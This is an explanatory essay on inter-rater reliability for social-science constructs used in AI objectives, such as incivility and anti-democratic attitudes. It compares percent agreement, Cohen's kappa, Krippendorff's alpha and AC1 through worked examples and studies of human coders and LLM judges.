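# Whether human raters and LLM judges can apply social-science constructs consistently

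## What it means to apply a construct consistently

Some AI systems rank, filter or write text to promote or reduce something that social scientists have named and measured. For instance, a social media feed might show less content that expresses anti-democratic attitudes. This requires someone to decide which posts express those attitudes, and a second person reading the same post should reach the same decision.

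In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Hancock and colleagues (2023) built a feed of this kind. They turned established variables for anti-democratic attitudes into rating instructions for people and for a large language model (LLM), and re-ranked political feeds by the ratings. They use the term *societal objective function* for a ranking or training objective built by turning a social-science construct into labels for content.

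A *construct* is a property, such as incivility or partisan animosity, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from evidence. A *codebook* is the written instructions for making that inference. It contains definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and usually examples. A *rater* is any person or model that assigns the labels. Human raters include trained coders, who have learned the codebook, usually through practice rounds and discussion, and crowd workers, who have signed up online and had little or no training. An *LLM judge* is a large language model whose prompt contains a codebook, definition or rubric, followed by the text to label.

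Real codebooks can contain detailed rules that nobody would guess from a category's name. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reformatted three codebooks from political science so that both people and LLMs could use them. One sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories and runs to about 1,600 words; another, for party manifestos, has 142 categories. The Pakistani codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. Neither group may be a state force, so students fighting the police count as a "violent political demonstration", unless there are two or more clashes around the same event, which count as a "riot".

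### From a word to a score

Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) gave political scientists what is now the standard account of the steps between a word and a label. It starts with the *background concept*, the broad set of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers pick or write one specific definition from that set, the *systematized concept*. They then choose indicators, the procedures that produce scores, and use them to score individual cases. Odd scores can lead researchers to repair an indicator, and sometimes to amend the definition.

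The word "protest" illustrates the steps from a background concept to a score. The background concept includes marches, pickets, sit-ins and vigils, and perhaps a crowd cheering a politician. Halterman and Keith point out that two projects treat that last case in opposite ways. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for sorting events into types, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class. These are two systematized concepts, and each needs its own indicator, which here is a codebook entry plus a procedure for applying it to a news story. The score is the label a story receives.

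Suppose a news story reports that four hundred people gathered outside a statehouse to cheer a governor's new bill. A Consortium coder should label the event a protest, but a CAMEO coder should not. If someone pools their labels, the two coders will look inconsistent on every such rally. More training won't help, because each is correctly applying the definition they were given.

The same problem is harder to spot with an LLM judge. If a researcher gives the model only the label "protest", the model applies some blend of the word's uses in its training text. Halterman and Keith warn that even a model given the whole codebook may still fall back on the meaning it learned in pretraining. Either way, the score reflects the background concept rather than the researcher's definition.

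Adcock and Collier wanted to keep arguments about definitions separate from arguments about measurement. CAMEO's definition of protest, for example, excludes pro-government rallies. Someone who objects that its protest counts miss a huge pro-government rally is objecting to the definition, while someone who finds that CAMEO coders kept labelling such rallies as protests anyway has found a measurement problem. Retraining the raters fixes only the measurement problem. Looking back on this work in a commentary for Collier's *Working with Concepts* (2026), Adcock still thinks that researchers should defend a definition by their goals and context and stop calling rival definitions wrong. On that view, whether a supportive rally is a protest depends on the codebook and its purpose.

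### Reliability, validity and how much the rater must infer

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it is correct. It criticizes teams who label data for AI because they mostly check only whether raters agree. Raters can agree because they share a misreading. For example, if two CAMEO coders both forget the exclusion for supportive gatherings, they will miscode every such gathering in the same way.

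*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which independent raters give the same labels to the same texts. Its coefficients correct for agreement by chance. A single rater may also label the same text differently at different times. Researchers can test for this by giving her the same texts again after some time, but they rarely do. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive reported such a test.

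*Construct validity* is the degree to which labels track the construct, and no coefficient can establish it. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, know of no technical tool that can show whether voting behaviour or the sentiment of someone's tweets is the better measure of being liberal or conservative. Deciding between them requires a theory of what those words mean. Two raters could each apply a rule with perfect consistency and still disagree about Donald Trump. He supported public health care in his campaign and criticized the Iraq war, so a rater who went by issue positions might place him near the centre, while a rater who went by whose side he took would not.

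Methodologists disagree about whether unreliable scores can be valid. Some say they can, because random errors cancel out and the scores are right on average. Others require both random and systematic error to be small. Systematic error leans one way, for example against one group's texts, so it does not average out. For AI objectives, the answer probably depends on who is relying on the scores. An experimenter who only needs a feed as a whole to shift can tolerate a fair amount of random error, but averaging doesn't help someone whose post is wrongly demoted because of a single score.

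How consistently raters apply a construct depends a good deal on how much they have to infer. Content analysts distinguish *manifest* content, which is explicit in a text, from *latent* content, which the reader has to infer. Two tasks from Harvey and colleagues illustrate the difference: identifying who is speaking in a video and determining what the speaker intends. Codebook writers can raise agreement by tying a construct more closely to manifest content. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on a rule to label every post containing the phrase "rigged election", but the rule would include posts that debunk the claim and miss posts that make it in other words.

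Gerring (1999) argues in *What Makes a Concept Good?* that social scientists who kept to things they could observe or count, such as deaths and votes, would have very little of importance to say. Attitudes are mostly latent, so readers have to infer them from tone, target and context, and different readers bring different assumptions. People's judgements differ even on surface features such as the skin tone of someone in a photograph, an example that Harvey and colleagues take from earlier work.

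### Legibility as a reason to choose one construct over another

A designer usually has several candidate constructs for an objective. One proposed criterion for choosing among them is *legibility*, which means that raters can apply the construct consistently and the people it affects can understand it.

The case for consistent rating is that an objective has no fixed meaning if raters interpret it differently. What the feed demotes then depends on who did the labelling, or on which model and prompt the designers used, and nobody can tell whether the system has met its objective. The case for public understanding is that it lets people check how the objective is applied. People who can't understand an objective can't tell a mistaken label from a correct application of a rule they dislike, so their complaints provide little information.

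A construct can pass one of these tests and fail the other. CAMEO's exclusion of supportive gatherings is short, and coders could presumably learn it in a minute, yet the organizer of a rally would be puzzled to find that her event was not a protest. "Disrespectful" has the opposite problem. Everyone knows the word, and two people who both feel sure of it may label the same post differently. (Feeling sure is also weak evidence of understanding. What users need to grasp is the systematized concept behind the ranking, and an everyday word can hide the fact that they haven't.)

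Neither demand is new. Gerring proposed eight criteria for a good concept: familiarity, resonance, parsimony, coherence, differentiation, depth, theoretical utility and field utility. Familiarity, the fit between a definition and established usage, is the closest to public understanding. Resonance is the "cognitive click" of a term, which he thinks "ideology" has and "belief-system" lacks. It helps users remember what a feed is for, but a catchy term can still be opaque. Differentiation, how clearly a concept is distinguished from similar ones, is the closest to consistent rating. *A Criterial Framework for Concept Evaluation in Social Practice and Scholarship* (Howie and Bagnall, 2020) later proposed another eight criteria, including clarity and resonance as intrinsic qualities of a concept.

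Gerring's more useful point is that his criteria conflict with each other. His running example is "ideology," for which an earlier analysis of his found at least 35 possible attributes. To distinguish it from worldview, political culture, public opinion and other related concepts, he uses six qualifications, including that an ideology is coherent but not rigorously systematic, persists through time, and is partisan. Coders might do well with such a list, but few people outside a university would recognize it as what they mean by the word. A designer who adds exclusions and clarifications to raise agreement faces the same trade-off between differentiation and familiarity.

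Durkheim thought the gap between scientific and lay concepts was often unavoidable, and recommended a new term wherever it grew too wide. Gerring accepts that social scientists need some specialized vocabulary but considers every departure from ordinary language a drawback. Journal readers can look up a specialized definition, but on a platform the departure can mislead users. A company that says it is reducing "toxic" posts, while its raters apply a narrow technical definition, encourages users to judge the system by the wrong standard. With a made-up term, users would at least know there was a definition to look up.

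Adcock reports a related charge by Frederic Schaffer, who studies concepts from the interpretive side of political science. Schaffer accuses researchers of "one-sidedness" because they keep the meanings that matter to them and ignore those that matter to the people they study. Adcock does not accept Schaffer's account of Adcock's work with Collier, but the charge seems to have more force when the definition is used to rank people's posts than when it is only used to describe them. Adcock's own advice, to justify a definition by its purpose, also gives researchers a reason to consider what the definition means to users. If users are supposed to be able to check the system, their understanding of the definition is part of its purpose.

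### Why raters disagree

Two raters may disagree because of carelessness, unclear rules or texts, or a real difference over what the concept means. The labels alone don't reveal the cause. Harvey and colleagues divide the causes more finely, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers in North America. Those sources are a reasonable basis for listing what goes wrong, but not for estimating how often each problem occurs.

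Careless raters don't follow their instructions. Much of the literature focuses on crowd workers who game the task for pay. The interviewees talked more about honest mistakes caused by fatigue or by shortcuts, such as judging sentiment from keywords without reading the text properly. More training, feedback, or dropping the worst raters can help.

Even careful raters can disagree when the rules are unclear. In Halterman and Keith's version of the Pakistani codebook, an example under "violent political demonstration" describes a man killed and his brother injured by rivals over a land dispute. The accompanying note classes the event as a riot because the motive was not political. But the definition of a riot requires sizeable groups or a crowd, and the report mentions neither. A rater who follows the definition will therefore classify the event differently from one who follows the example,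 and both can cite the codebook. In other cases, the text lacks the information a rater needs. A reply that reads "great idea, do it" can't be classified by anyone who hasn't seen the post above it. Better rules wouldn't help; the rater needs to see the thread or be allowed to say that she can't tell.

Raters can still disagree about what a construct means when the rules are clear and they have full context. For example, a codebook might cover posts "undermining legitimate authority", and two raters might disagree about whether a particular court is legitimate. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a refined set of labels for this problem too. Those changes will often raise agreement between raters, but they do so by adopting one view of what counts as legitimate, and the people who read the feed will still disagree about it.

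LLM judges may be less careless than human raters because they don't get tired. But Harvey and colleagues also list the rater's identity as a source of trouble, giving the example of AI-generated labels in a task meant to elicit human preferences. If the construct is "what users of this forum find disrespectful", a model's label may be the wrong kind of evidence even if the model follows the prompt faithfully.

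Telling these causes apart requires planning before labelling starts. A "cannot be determined" option helps separate bad texts from bad rules. Having raters label the same texts twice also helps. A rater who changes her answer the second time was probably careless or unsure, while raters who each repeat their answers but disagree with one another may hold different views of the concept. This test can't fully separate the causes, because a rater can settle on her own reading of a vague rule and apply it consistently for weeks, but it is still better than assuming carelessness. According to Harvey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that managers did assume carelessness. They treated widespread disagreement as a sign of bad work, rejected the labels of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them. If the instructions were at fault, replacement raters would have disagreed too.

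## How agreement between raters is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is *percent agreement*, the share of texts to which both gave the same label. Researchers often also report a coefficient that corrects for agreement expected by chance. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), dozens of these coefficients exist, but Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. The same paper cites a 2018 comparison by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different values on the same data.

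### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders, Ana and Tom, label the same 100 posts as "civil" or "uncivil".

| | Tom: uncivil | Tom: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: uncivil | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana: civil | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 posts, so percent agreement is 90%. But much of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read anything. Each calls 90% of posts civil. If they dealt out their labels at random, they would both say "civil" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of posts and both say "uncivil" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the coders actually achieved:

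$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains why percent agreement is hard to compare across studies without a correction for chance. Percent agreement depends on the number of categories. Coders who pick labels at random agree on half the texts if there are two labels, but only on a third if there are three. It also depends on how common each label is. If 95% of texts belong to one category, coders who label at random at those rates agree on 90.5% of texts, so coders who agree on 90% are doing slightly worse than chance.

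### Krippendorff's alpha and when to use each measure

Alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much the labels on the same text differ. $D_e$ is how much two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ, regardless of text or coder. Ana and Tom disagree on 10 of 100 posts, so $D_o$ is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 20 are "uncivil" and 180 are "civil", so two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (20/200) × (180/199) ≈ 0.181. Alpha is therefore $1 - D_o/D_e$ = 1 − 0.10/0.181 ≈ 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

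The two coefficients differ more when coders use a label at different rates, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rates, while alpha uses the pooled rates. Suppose Tom has a lower threshold and flags 30 posts, including all 10 that Ana flags. They now agree on 80 posts, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa is too high in such cases because it treats part of the systematic disagreement as chance.

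Artstein and Poesio defend kappa as a way to judge how much confidence to place in the labels that particular coders agree on. For example, an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more confidence. To test whether other coders could reproduce the labels, Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or another coefficient with pooled rates. An AI objective normally needs this test, since the people or models who label posts later won't be the ones whose reliability was tested. The difference between the coefficients is usually small in practice, and it shrinks as the number of coders grows.

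The number of raters, gaps in the labels and the type of scale usually matter more to the choice:

| | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two | Two | Two or more |
| Missing labels | Only texts that both labelled | Only texts that both labelled | Every text with at least two labels |
| Ordered scales | A near miss counts as a full disagreement | The same, except in a weighted version | Larger gaps count for more |
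| Chance correction | None | Each rater's own label rates | Pooled label rates |

Researchers with three or more raters sometimes average percent agreement or Cohen's kappa over every pair of raters. Others use a coefficient that Fleiss published in 1971 and called kappa, although it pools the raters' label rates as alpha does. A "kappa" reported for five coders may therefore not be Cohen's kappa.

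Alpha works well with missing labels, which are common when many crowd workers each label a few posts. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers judge 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 possible labels blank. The calculation discards only one of the 41 labels they gave, because no one else labeled that item and there is nothing to compare it with.

For ordered scales, alpha weights each disagreement by its size. If a researcher treats the scale points as equally spaced, the weight is the square of the gap, so a three-step gap counts nine times as much as a one-step gap. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on whether they made an election challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories. It was 0.76 when they were treated as ranks,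 because most disagreements were only one step apart. The higher figure is the right one for a study of average tone. But if a feed demotes every post above some point on a scale, a one-step disagreement across that point changes whether the post is demoted, so designers should also calculate agreement on that yes-or-no decision.

### Why rare constructs get low scores

Now suppose Ana and Tom label a different 100 posts, and each labels half of them "uncivil". Both say "uncivil" on 45 posts, both say "civil" on 45, and each alone says "uncivil" on 5, so percent agreement is still 90%. But chance agreement is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Alpha is also 0.80.

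The gap between raw agreement and kappa is a serious issue for AI objectives, because many of the things designers want to reduce, such as threats or support for political violence, are rare in an ordinary feed. LLM judges can show the same gap. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called it a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*, and methodologists have argued ever since about whether it is a defect.

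Artstein and Poesio think the low score is justified. When one label is very common, coders can agree on most texts without distinguishing between them, so they should be judged on whether they agree on the rare label. When a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one coder's uses of it that the other coder confirms. Tom confirmed 5 of the 10 posts that Ana called uncivil in the first sample, and 45 of 50 in the second. If a feed demoted the posts Ana flagged in the first sample, Tom would consider half of those demotions mistakes, even though the two agreed on 90% of the sample.

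Kappa can fall when a category becomes rarer, even if the coders' error rate stays the same. If two coders each mislabel a random 5% of posts, their kappa is 0.81 when half the posts are uncivil, 0.61 when 10% are, and 0.25 when 2% are. Their "uncivil" labels do become less accurate, though. When 2% of posts are uncivil, nearly three quarters of the posts that a coder flags are civil, because the mislabeled civil posts outnumber the correctly labeled uncivil ones.

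Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, a reply to Krippendorff, come close to saying that the dispute is about the purpose of an agreement coefficient. They are concerned with coders' ability to give consistent results, while Krippendorff defines reliability by whether researchers can rely on the data. A single coefficient can't serve both purposes when the construct is rare.

Feng and Zhao favour AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels,

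$$p_e = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{1/4} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of texts that the raters put in one category. The one half is how often two raters would agree if both guessed. The fraction after it is an estimate of how often they do guess, on the assumption that harder tasks produce a more even split of labels. For Ana and Tom's first sample, $\pi$ is 0.1, chance agreement is 18% instead of 82%, and AC1 is 0.88.

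In earlier experiments and simulations that Feng and Zhao cite, alpha's estimate of chance agreement was higher for easy tasks than for hard ones. If chance agreement means agreement by guessing, it should rise with difficulty, as AC1's estimate did. According to AgreeStat, a site that promotes Gwet's methods, kappa can also be unstable. With two raters, some patterns of ratings leave its standard error above 0.3 no matter how many texts they label. Krippendorff responds to the paradox by arguing that data with very little variation contain too little information to show whether coders are reliable. Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists in data that meet Krippendorff's own test for adequate information.

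AC1 has a weakness that matters a lot for rare constructs. Suppose Tom stops reading and labels every post civil, while Ana still flags 10:

| 100 posts, 90% agreement in each case | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts are rare (5, 5, 5, 85) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Labels split evenly (45, 5, 5, 45) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tom labels everything civil | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

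AC1 is slightly higher when Tom doesn't read the posts than when he does. AC1's assumption about guessing is also doubtful for some tasks. If half the posts are in Spanish and half in English, coders who sort them by language will split their labels evenly without guessing.

For a system that acts on the rare label, kappa or alpha therefore seems the safer choice, reported with the full table of counts so that readers can see how often coders agreed when one of them used that label. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice that the sample should also contain enough of each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. At Ana and Tom's rates, 100 posts produce one chance agreement on "uncivil", so they would need about 500. Researchers can save effort by adding uncivil posts to the sample, but this raises kappa, as the even split shows, and the result no longer describes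 the feed.

### Where the cut-offs come from

By Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, data with an alpha of at least 0.800 are reliable, data between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unusable. Landis and Koch (1977), whose bands are popular in medicine, call values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Ana and Tom's 0.44 is therefore moderate agreement by Landis and Koch's bands but unusable by Krippendorff's cut-offs.

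According to Artstein and Poesio, the stricter thresholds come from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, who described the 0.667 boundary in very cautious terms. Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers in that field began treating them as targets. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their cutoffs. Artstein and Poesio think that deciding what level of agreement is adequate for a given purpose is "little more than a black art".

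Sampling error also makes a fixed cut-off harder to apply. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff put the 95% confidence interval for alpha at 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 1% chance that the true value is below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it is below 0.80, so the ratings almost certainly meet a cut-off of 0.70 but not one of 0.80. Intervals are wider for small samples of rare constructs. By the usual large-sample formula, the interval around Ana and Tom's 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". Some papers report instead that kappa is significantly above zero. Cohen considered this trivial, since nobody would use a codebook that was only better than random labelling.

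### What a good coefficient can hide

Raters who share a mistake will agree about it, and some common practices make shared mistakes more likely. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, warns against choosing coders who know each other well or have a stake in the results. He also warns against training them thoroughly without recording how, and against letting them discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. These practices raise agreement, but a new team with only the written codebook may be unable to reproduce the labels. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two coders, partly because a larger group is less likely to share an odd reading of the guidelines.

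Kappa and alpha also don't distinguish random errors from disagreements about what a concept means. Ana and Tom's ten disagreements might all be slips. Or the five posts that only Ana flagged might all contain swearing aimed at nobody, while the five that only Tom flagged are politely worded accusations of lying. Kappa is 0.44 either way, but in the second case the coders are applying different concepts of incivility, and the codebook doesn't specify which one to use.

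In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008), which Artstein and Poesio describe, models trained on very noisy labels could learn well if the raters' disagreements had no pattern. They did poorly when the disagreements had a pattern, even if overall agreement was high. The only way to find such a pattern is to look at the disputed texts.

A total score can also hide unreliable parts. Suppose a codebook counts four signs of incivility: insults, swearing, threats and stereotypes. If Ana finds insults and swearing in a post while Tom finds threats and stereotypes, both give it a 2, even though they disagree about all four signs. Since alpha covers one variable at a time, researchers can detect such disagreement by calculating alpha for each sign as well as for the total.

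In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found a milder version of this in an LLM judge. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, but five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu also cites Chang and colleagues (2026), who showed that a judge can pass a test of overall agreement even when claims about the separate dimensions fail.

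### Repeatability is a different property

A rater's agreement with her own earlier labels is called *stability*, or repeatability. Krippendorff considers it weaker evidence than agreement between raters, because it detects when a rater changes her mind but not when she consistently applies an interpretation of the codebook that other raters don't share. Comparing independent raters detects both. Accuracy against a trusted standard would be stronger evidence still, but researchers rarely have such a standard.

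LLM judges can be extremely repeatable, which makes it easy to confuse stability with agreement. In a small pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores both times. Kappa for two such runs could be calculated as 1, but it would not measure inter-rater reliability. The runs share a model, a prompt and any misreading that comes with them, so they are like one rater scoring the answers twice. Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt measure only the randomness in how the model generates its output.

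In Zhu's larger test, on a harder set of answers, the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the checklist points that the answers did not contain, but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they did contain. Zhu ran this test once, so it's unclear how many of the errors would recur. But the errors lean so heavily towards leniency that they look more like a consistent bias than random variation. A measure of repeatability could miss such a bias, because a second run with the same prompt would probably repeat many of the errors.

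Instead of using a second rater, some evaluators calculate a coefficient of internal consistency, which measures whether answers that pass one item on a checklist tend to pass the others. One such coefficient, KR-20, can be calculated from a single run, without the correct verdicts. Zhu calculated it from the judge's verdicts and then from the correct ones, and got 0.52 both times, even though only the judge's verdicts contained errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. As with kappa when labels are rare, the choice of texts can change the coefficient even when the rater stays the same.

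Zhu recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with correct labels where they exist, and otherwise rewording its instructions to see whether the verdicts change. If the correct labels are themselves disputed, as with incivility, the nearest substitute is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of several human coders who applied the same codebook independently. Agreement between models from different companies would also be better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same model, although models trained on much the same web text may have learned the same misreading.

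## Reliability tests with trained human coders

Researchers often judge an LLM's labels by comparing them with those of trained coders. This comparison is less informative when the coders disagree with each other, and their level of agreement varies a lot between constructs and even between categories of the same construct.

### Incivility and intolerance in online comments

In *Online and Uncivil?*, Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014) had coders look for five kinds of incivility in about 6,400 comments on a local Arizona newspaper's website. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for each kind.

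| Category | What counts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Profanity, or words like "pissed" that would be improper in professional discourse | 0.91 |
| Pejorative for speech | A disparaging remark about how someone communicates | 0.74 |
| Reference to lying | Stating or implying that an idea, plan or policy is disingenuous | 0.73 |
| Name-calling | Mean-spirited or disparaging words about a person or group | 0.67 |
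| Aspersion | Mean-spirited or disparaging words about an idea, plan, policy or behaviour | 0.61 |

Only vulgarity reaches Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.800, and aspersion falls below even his limit for tentative conclusions. Vulgarity is the only category that coders could almost apply from a list of words. To code aspersion, they have to decide whether "this naive plan" is mean-spirited or ordinary criticism. Name-calling and aspersion differ only in their target, and a phrase like "this clown's budget" arguably targets both the person and the budget.

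Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* separates rude comments from intolerant ones. It treats incivility as a matter of tone, so a comment is uncivil if removing a swear word or an insult would make it civil without changing its substance. A comment is intolerant if its substance threatens people, discriminates against them, or denies them their rights. One example is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which contains no rude words. One might therefore expect coders to agree less about intolerance than about incivility.

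Rossini collected 55,053 comments on Brazilian political news, from a news portal's Facebook page and from the sites that published the stories, and sampled 12,330 for coding. Her two coders read each story before labelling its comments, and both labelled a test set of 636 comments. They agreed slightly more on intolerance (alpha 0.88) than on incivility (0.83). Alpha was 0.87 for whether a comment replied to someone, 0.86 for whether it expressed disagreement, 0.83 for whether it gave an opinion, and only 0.72 for the topic of the news story.

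The gap in reliability between intolerance and incivility depends on only a few comments. In the full sample of 12,330 comments, 7.8% were intolerant and 37.8% were uncivil. If the test set had the same mix, the coders disagreed about intolerance in roughly 11 comments and about incivility in roughly 51. Five more disagreements about intolerance would have closed the gap. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that intolerance is harder to code.

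Rossini considers intolerance less open to interpretation than incivility, and her codebook breaks it into recognizable forms, including racism, homophobia, religious intolerance and violent threats. But the 0.88 measures agreement on intolerance as a whole, so two coders would still agree if one chose "racism" and the other "hate speech". Combining categories may have raised the incivility figure in the same way, so her 0.83 isn't directly comparable with the separate figures from Coe, Kenski and Rains.

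Agreement also varied by platform. For incivility, alpha was 0.79 on Facebook and 0.88 on the news sites, while for intolerance it was 0.90 on Facebook and 0.85 on the news sites. Moderators at the news sites may have removed the most blatant intolerance before Rossini collected the comments, leaving fewer easy cases. An alpha measured on one platform may not hold on another.

Even choosing which stories were political took some judgement. Rossini checked her own selection on two samples of 167 posts. Alpha was 0.80 on a random sample, in which 19% of posts were political, and 0.75 on a sample in which half were. Adding cases of a rare category usually raises alpha if the error rate stays the same. Here alpha fell because raw agreement dropped from 93.4% to 87.5%. The political stories were presumably harder to classify than the rest.

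For someone building a feed, the choice between Rossini's two constructs, incivility and intolerance, matters more than a difference of a few hundredths in alpha. About half of the intolerant comments were civil in tone, and only 10.8% of the uncivil ones were intolerant. A feed that demoted uncivil comments with perfect reliability would miss about half of the intolerant ones, and about nine in ten of the comments it demoted would be uncivil but not intolerant.

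### Party positions in election manifestos

The Comparative Manifesto Project (CMP) estimates parties' positions from the promises in their manifestos. Coders split each manifesto into statements and assign each one to one of 56 policy categories or leave it uncoded. According to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002), the project's members did the coding themselves in the early years and relied on intensive group discussion for reliability. The project later hired coders and trained them with a written handbook and a reliability test.

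The categories can be hard to tell apart. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit 2011), gives an example from a New Zealand National Party manifesto. The project's master coding puts a promise of full employment under "Economic Goals", but puts a refusal to accept unemployment as a balancing factor in the economy, two statements later, under "Labour Groups: Positive". A careful coder could easily put both in the same category. The choice also affects the party's score, because the CMP's left-right index counts "Labour Groups: Positive" as left-wing and "Economic Goals" as neither left nor right.

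In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) tested how often coders make such choices incorrectly. They asked CMP-trained coders to recode two sample manifestos, from Britain and New Zealand, that were already divided into statements. Seventeen coders recoded one text and 12 recoded the other. They compared the coders' results with each other to measure reliability, and with the master coding to measure accuracy.

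From the second comparison they estimated a *misclassification matrix*. For each category in the master coding, the matrix gives the share of the coders' labels that went to each category. Suppose the master coding has ten statements under "Labour Groups: Positive" and ten coders label each of them. If 60 of the 100 labels match, 25 are "Economic Goals" and 15 are spread across other categories, those percentages form one row. Unlike a single kappa, the matrix shows which categories coders confuse, so researchers can work out how those errors affect an index.

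The left-right index is the percentage of statements in 13 right-wing categories minus the percentage in 13 left-wing ones. Suppose a manifesto is 40% right-wing, 10% left-wing and 50% neither, for a score of +30. Suppose also that coders mislabel a tenth of the right-wing statements as left-wing and another tenth as neither, and make the equivalent mistakes with left-wing statements at the same rates. They also put 5% of the neutral statements on each side. The coded manifesto is 35.5% right-wing and 14.5% left-wing, for a score of +21. The error rates are the same for both sides, but the errors still move the party towards the centre.

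In Benoit's slides, the master coding of one test document gives a left-right score of 25.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, while the median score among the test coders was 5.96. The coders may have made mistakes, but the gap could also mean that Andrea Volkens, who produced the master coding alone, applies some rules in a way the handbook doesn't convey.

Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the CMP should simplify its scheme significantly. Political scientists use the dataset widely, but nearly every manifesto in it had been coded only once, by one person, so users had no second set of labels to check. The project published a reliability coefficient, but Benoit explains that it was the correlation between a coder's category percentages on a training document and those of the master coding. A coder who swapped the labels of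 the two New Zealand statements about unemployment would get both wrong but still have the same percentages as the master coding, and therefore a perfect correlation.

In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge defend the CMP's estimates as robust and valid across many applications. They argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error greatly overstated the data's reliability and the other understated it, and they propose a new estimate based on classical test theory.

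The defenders and the critics may both be right, depending on the use. In the worked example, the errors multiply every party's score by 0.7, which keeps the parties in the same order. Someone who only wants to know which of two parties is further left would lose little. Someone measuring how far apart they are would underestimate the distance by 30%. (With a different coder for each manifesto, though, the factor probably varies, and then even the order can change.)

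### Moral foundations in tweets

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns. Hoover and colleagues (2020) applied it to the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a set of 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet for ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

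Annotators have to infer a lot to apply these labels. For example, a tweet might complain that officials left poor neighbourhoods without power for nine days after a storm. One annotator might see harm, another cheating because richer areas came first, and a third betrayal by people who had promised to help. All three plausibly explain why the writer is angry. Annotators could choose more than one label, so they didn't have to pick a single reading, but they did have to decide how faint a moral concern could be and still count.

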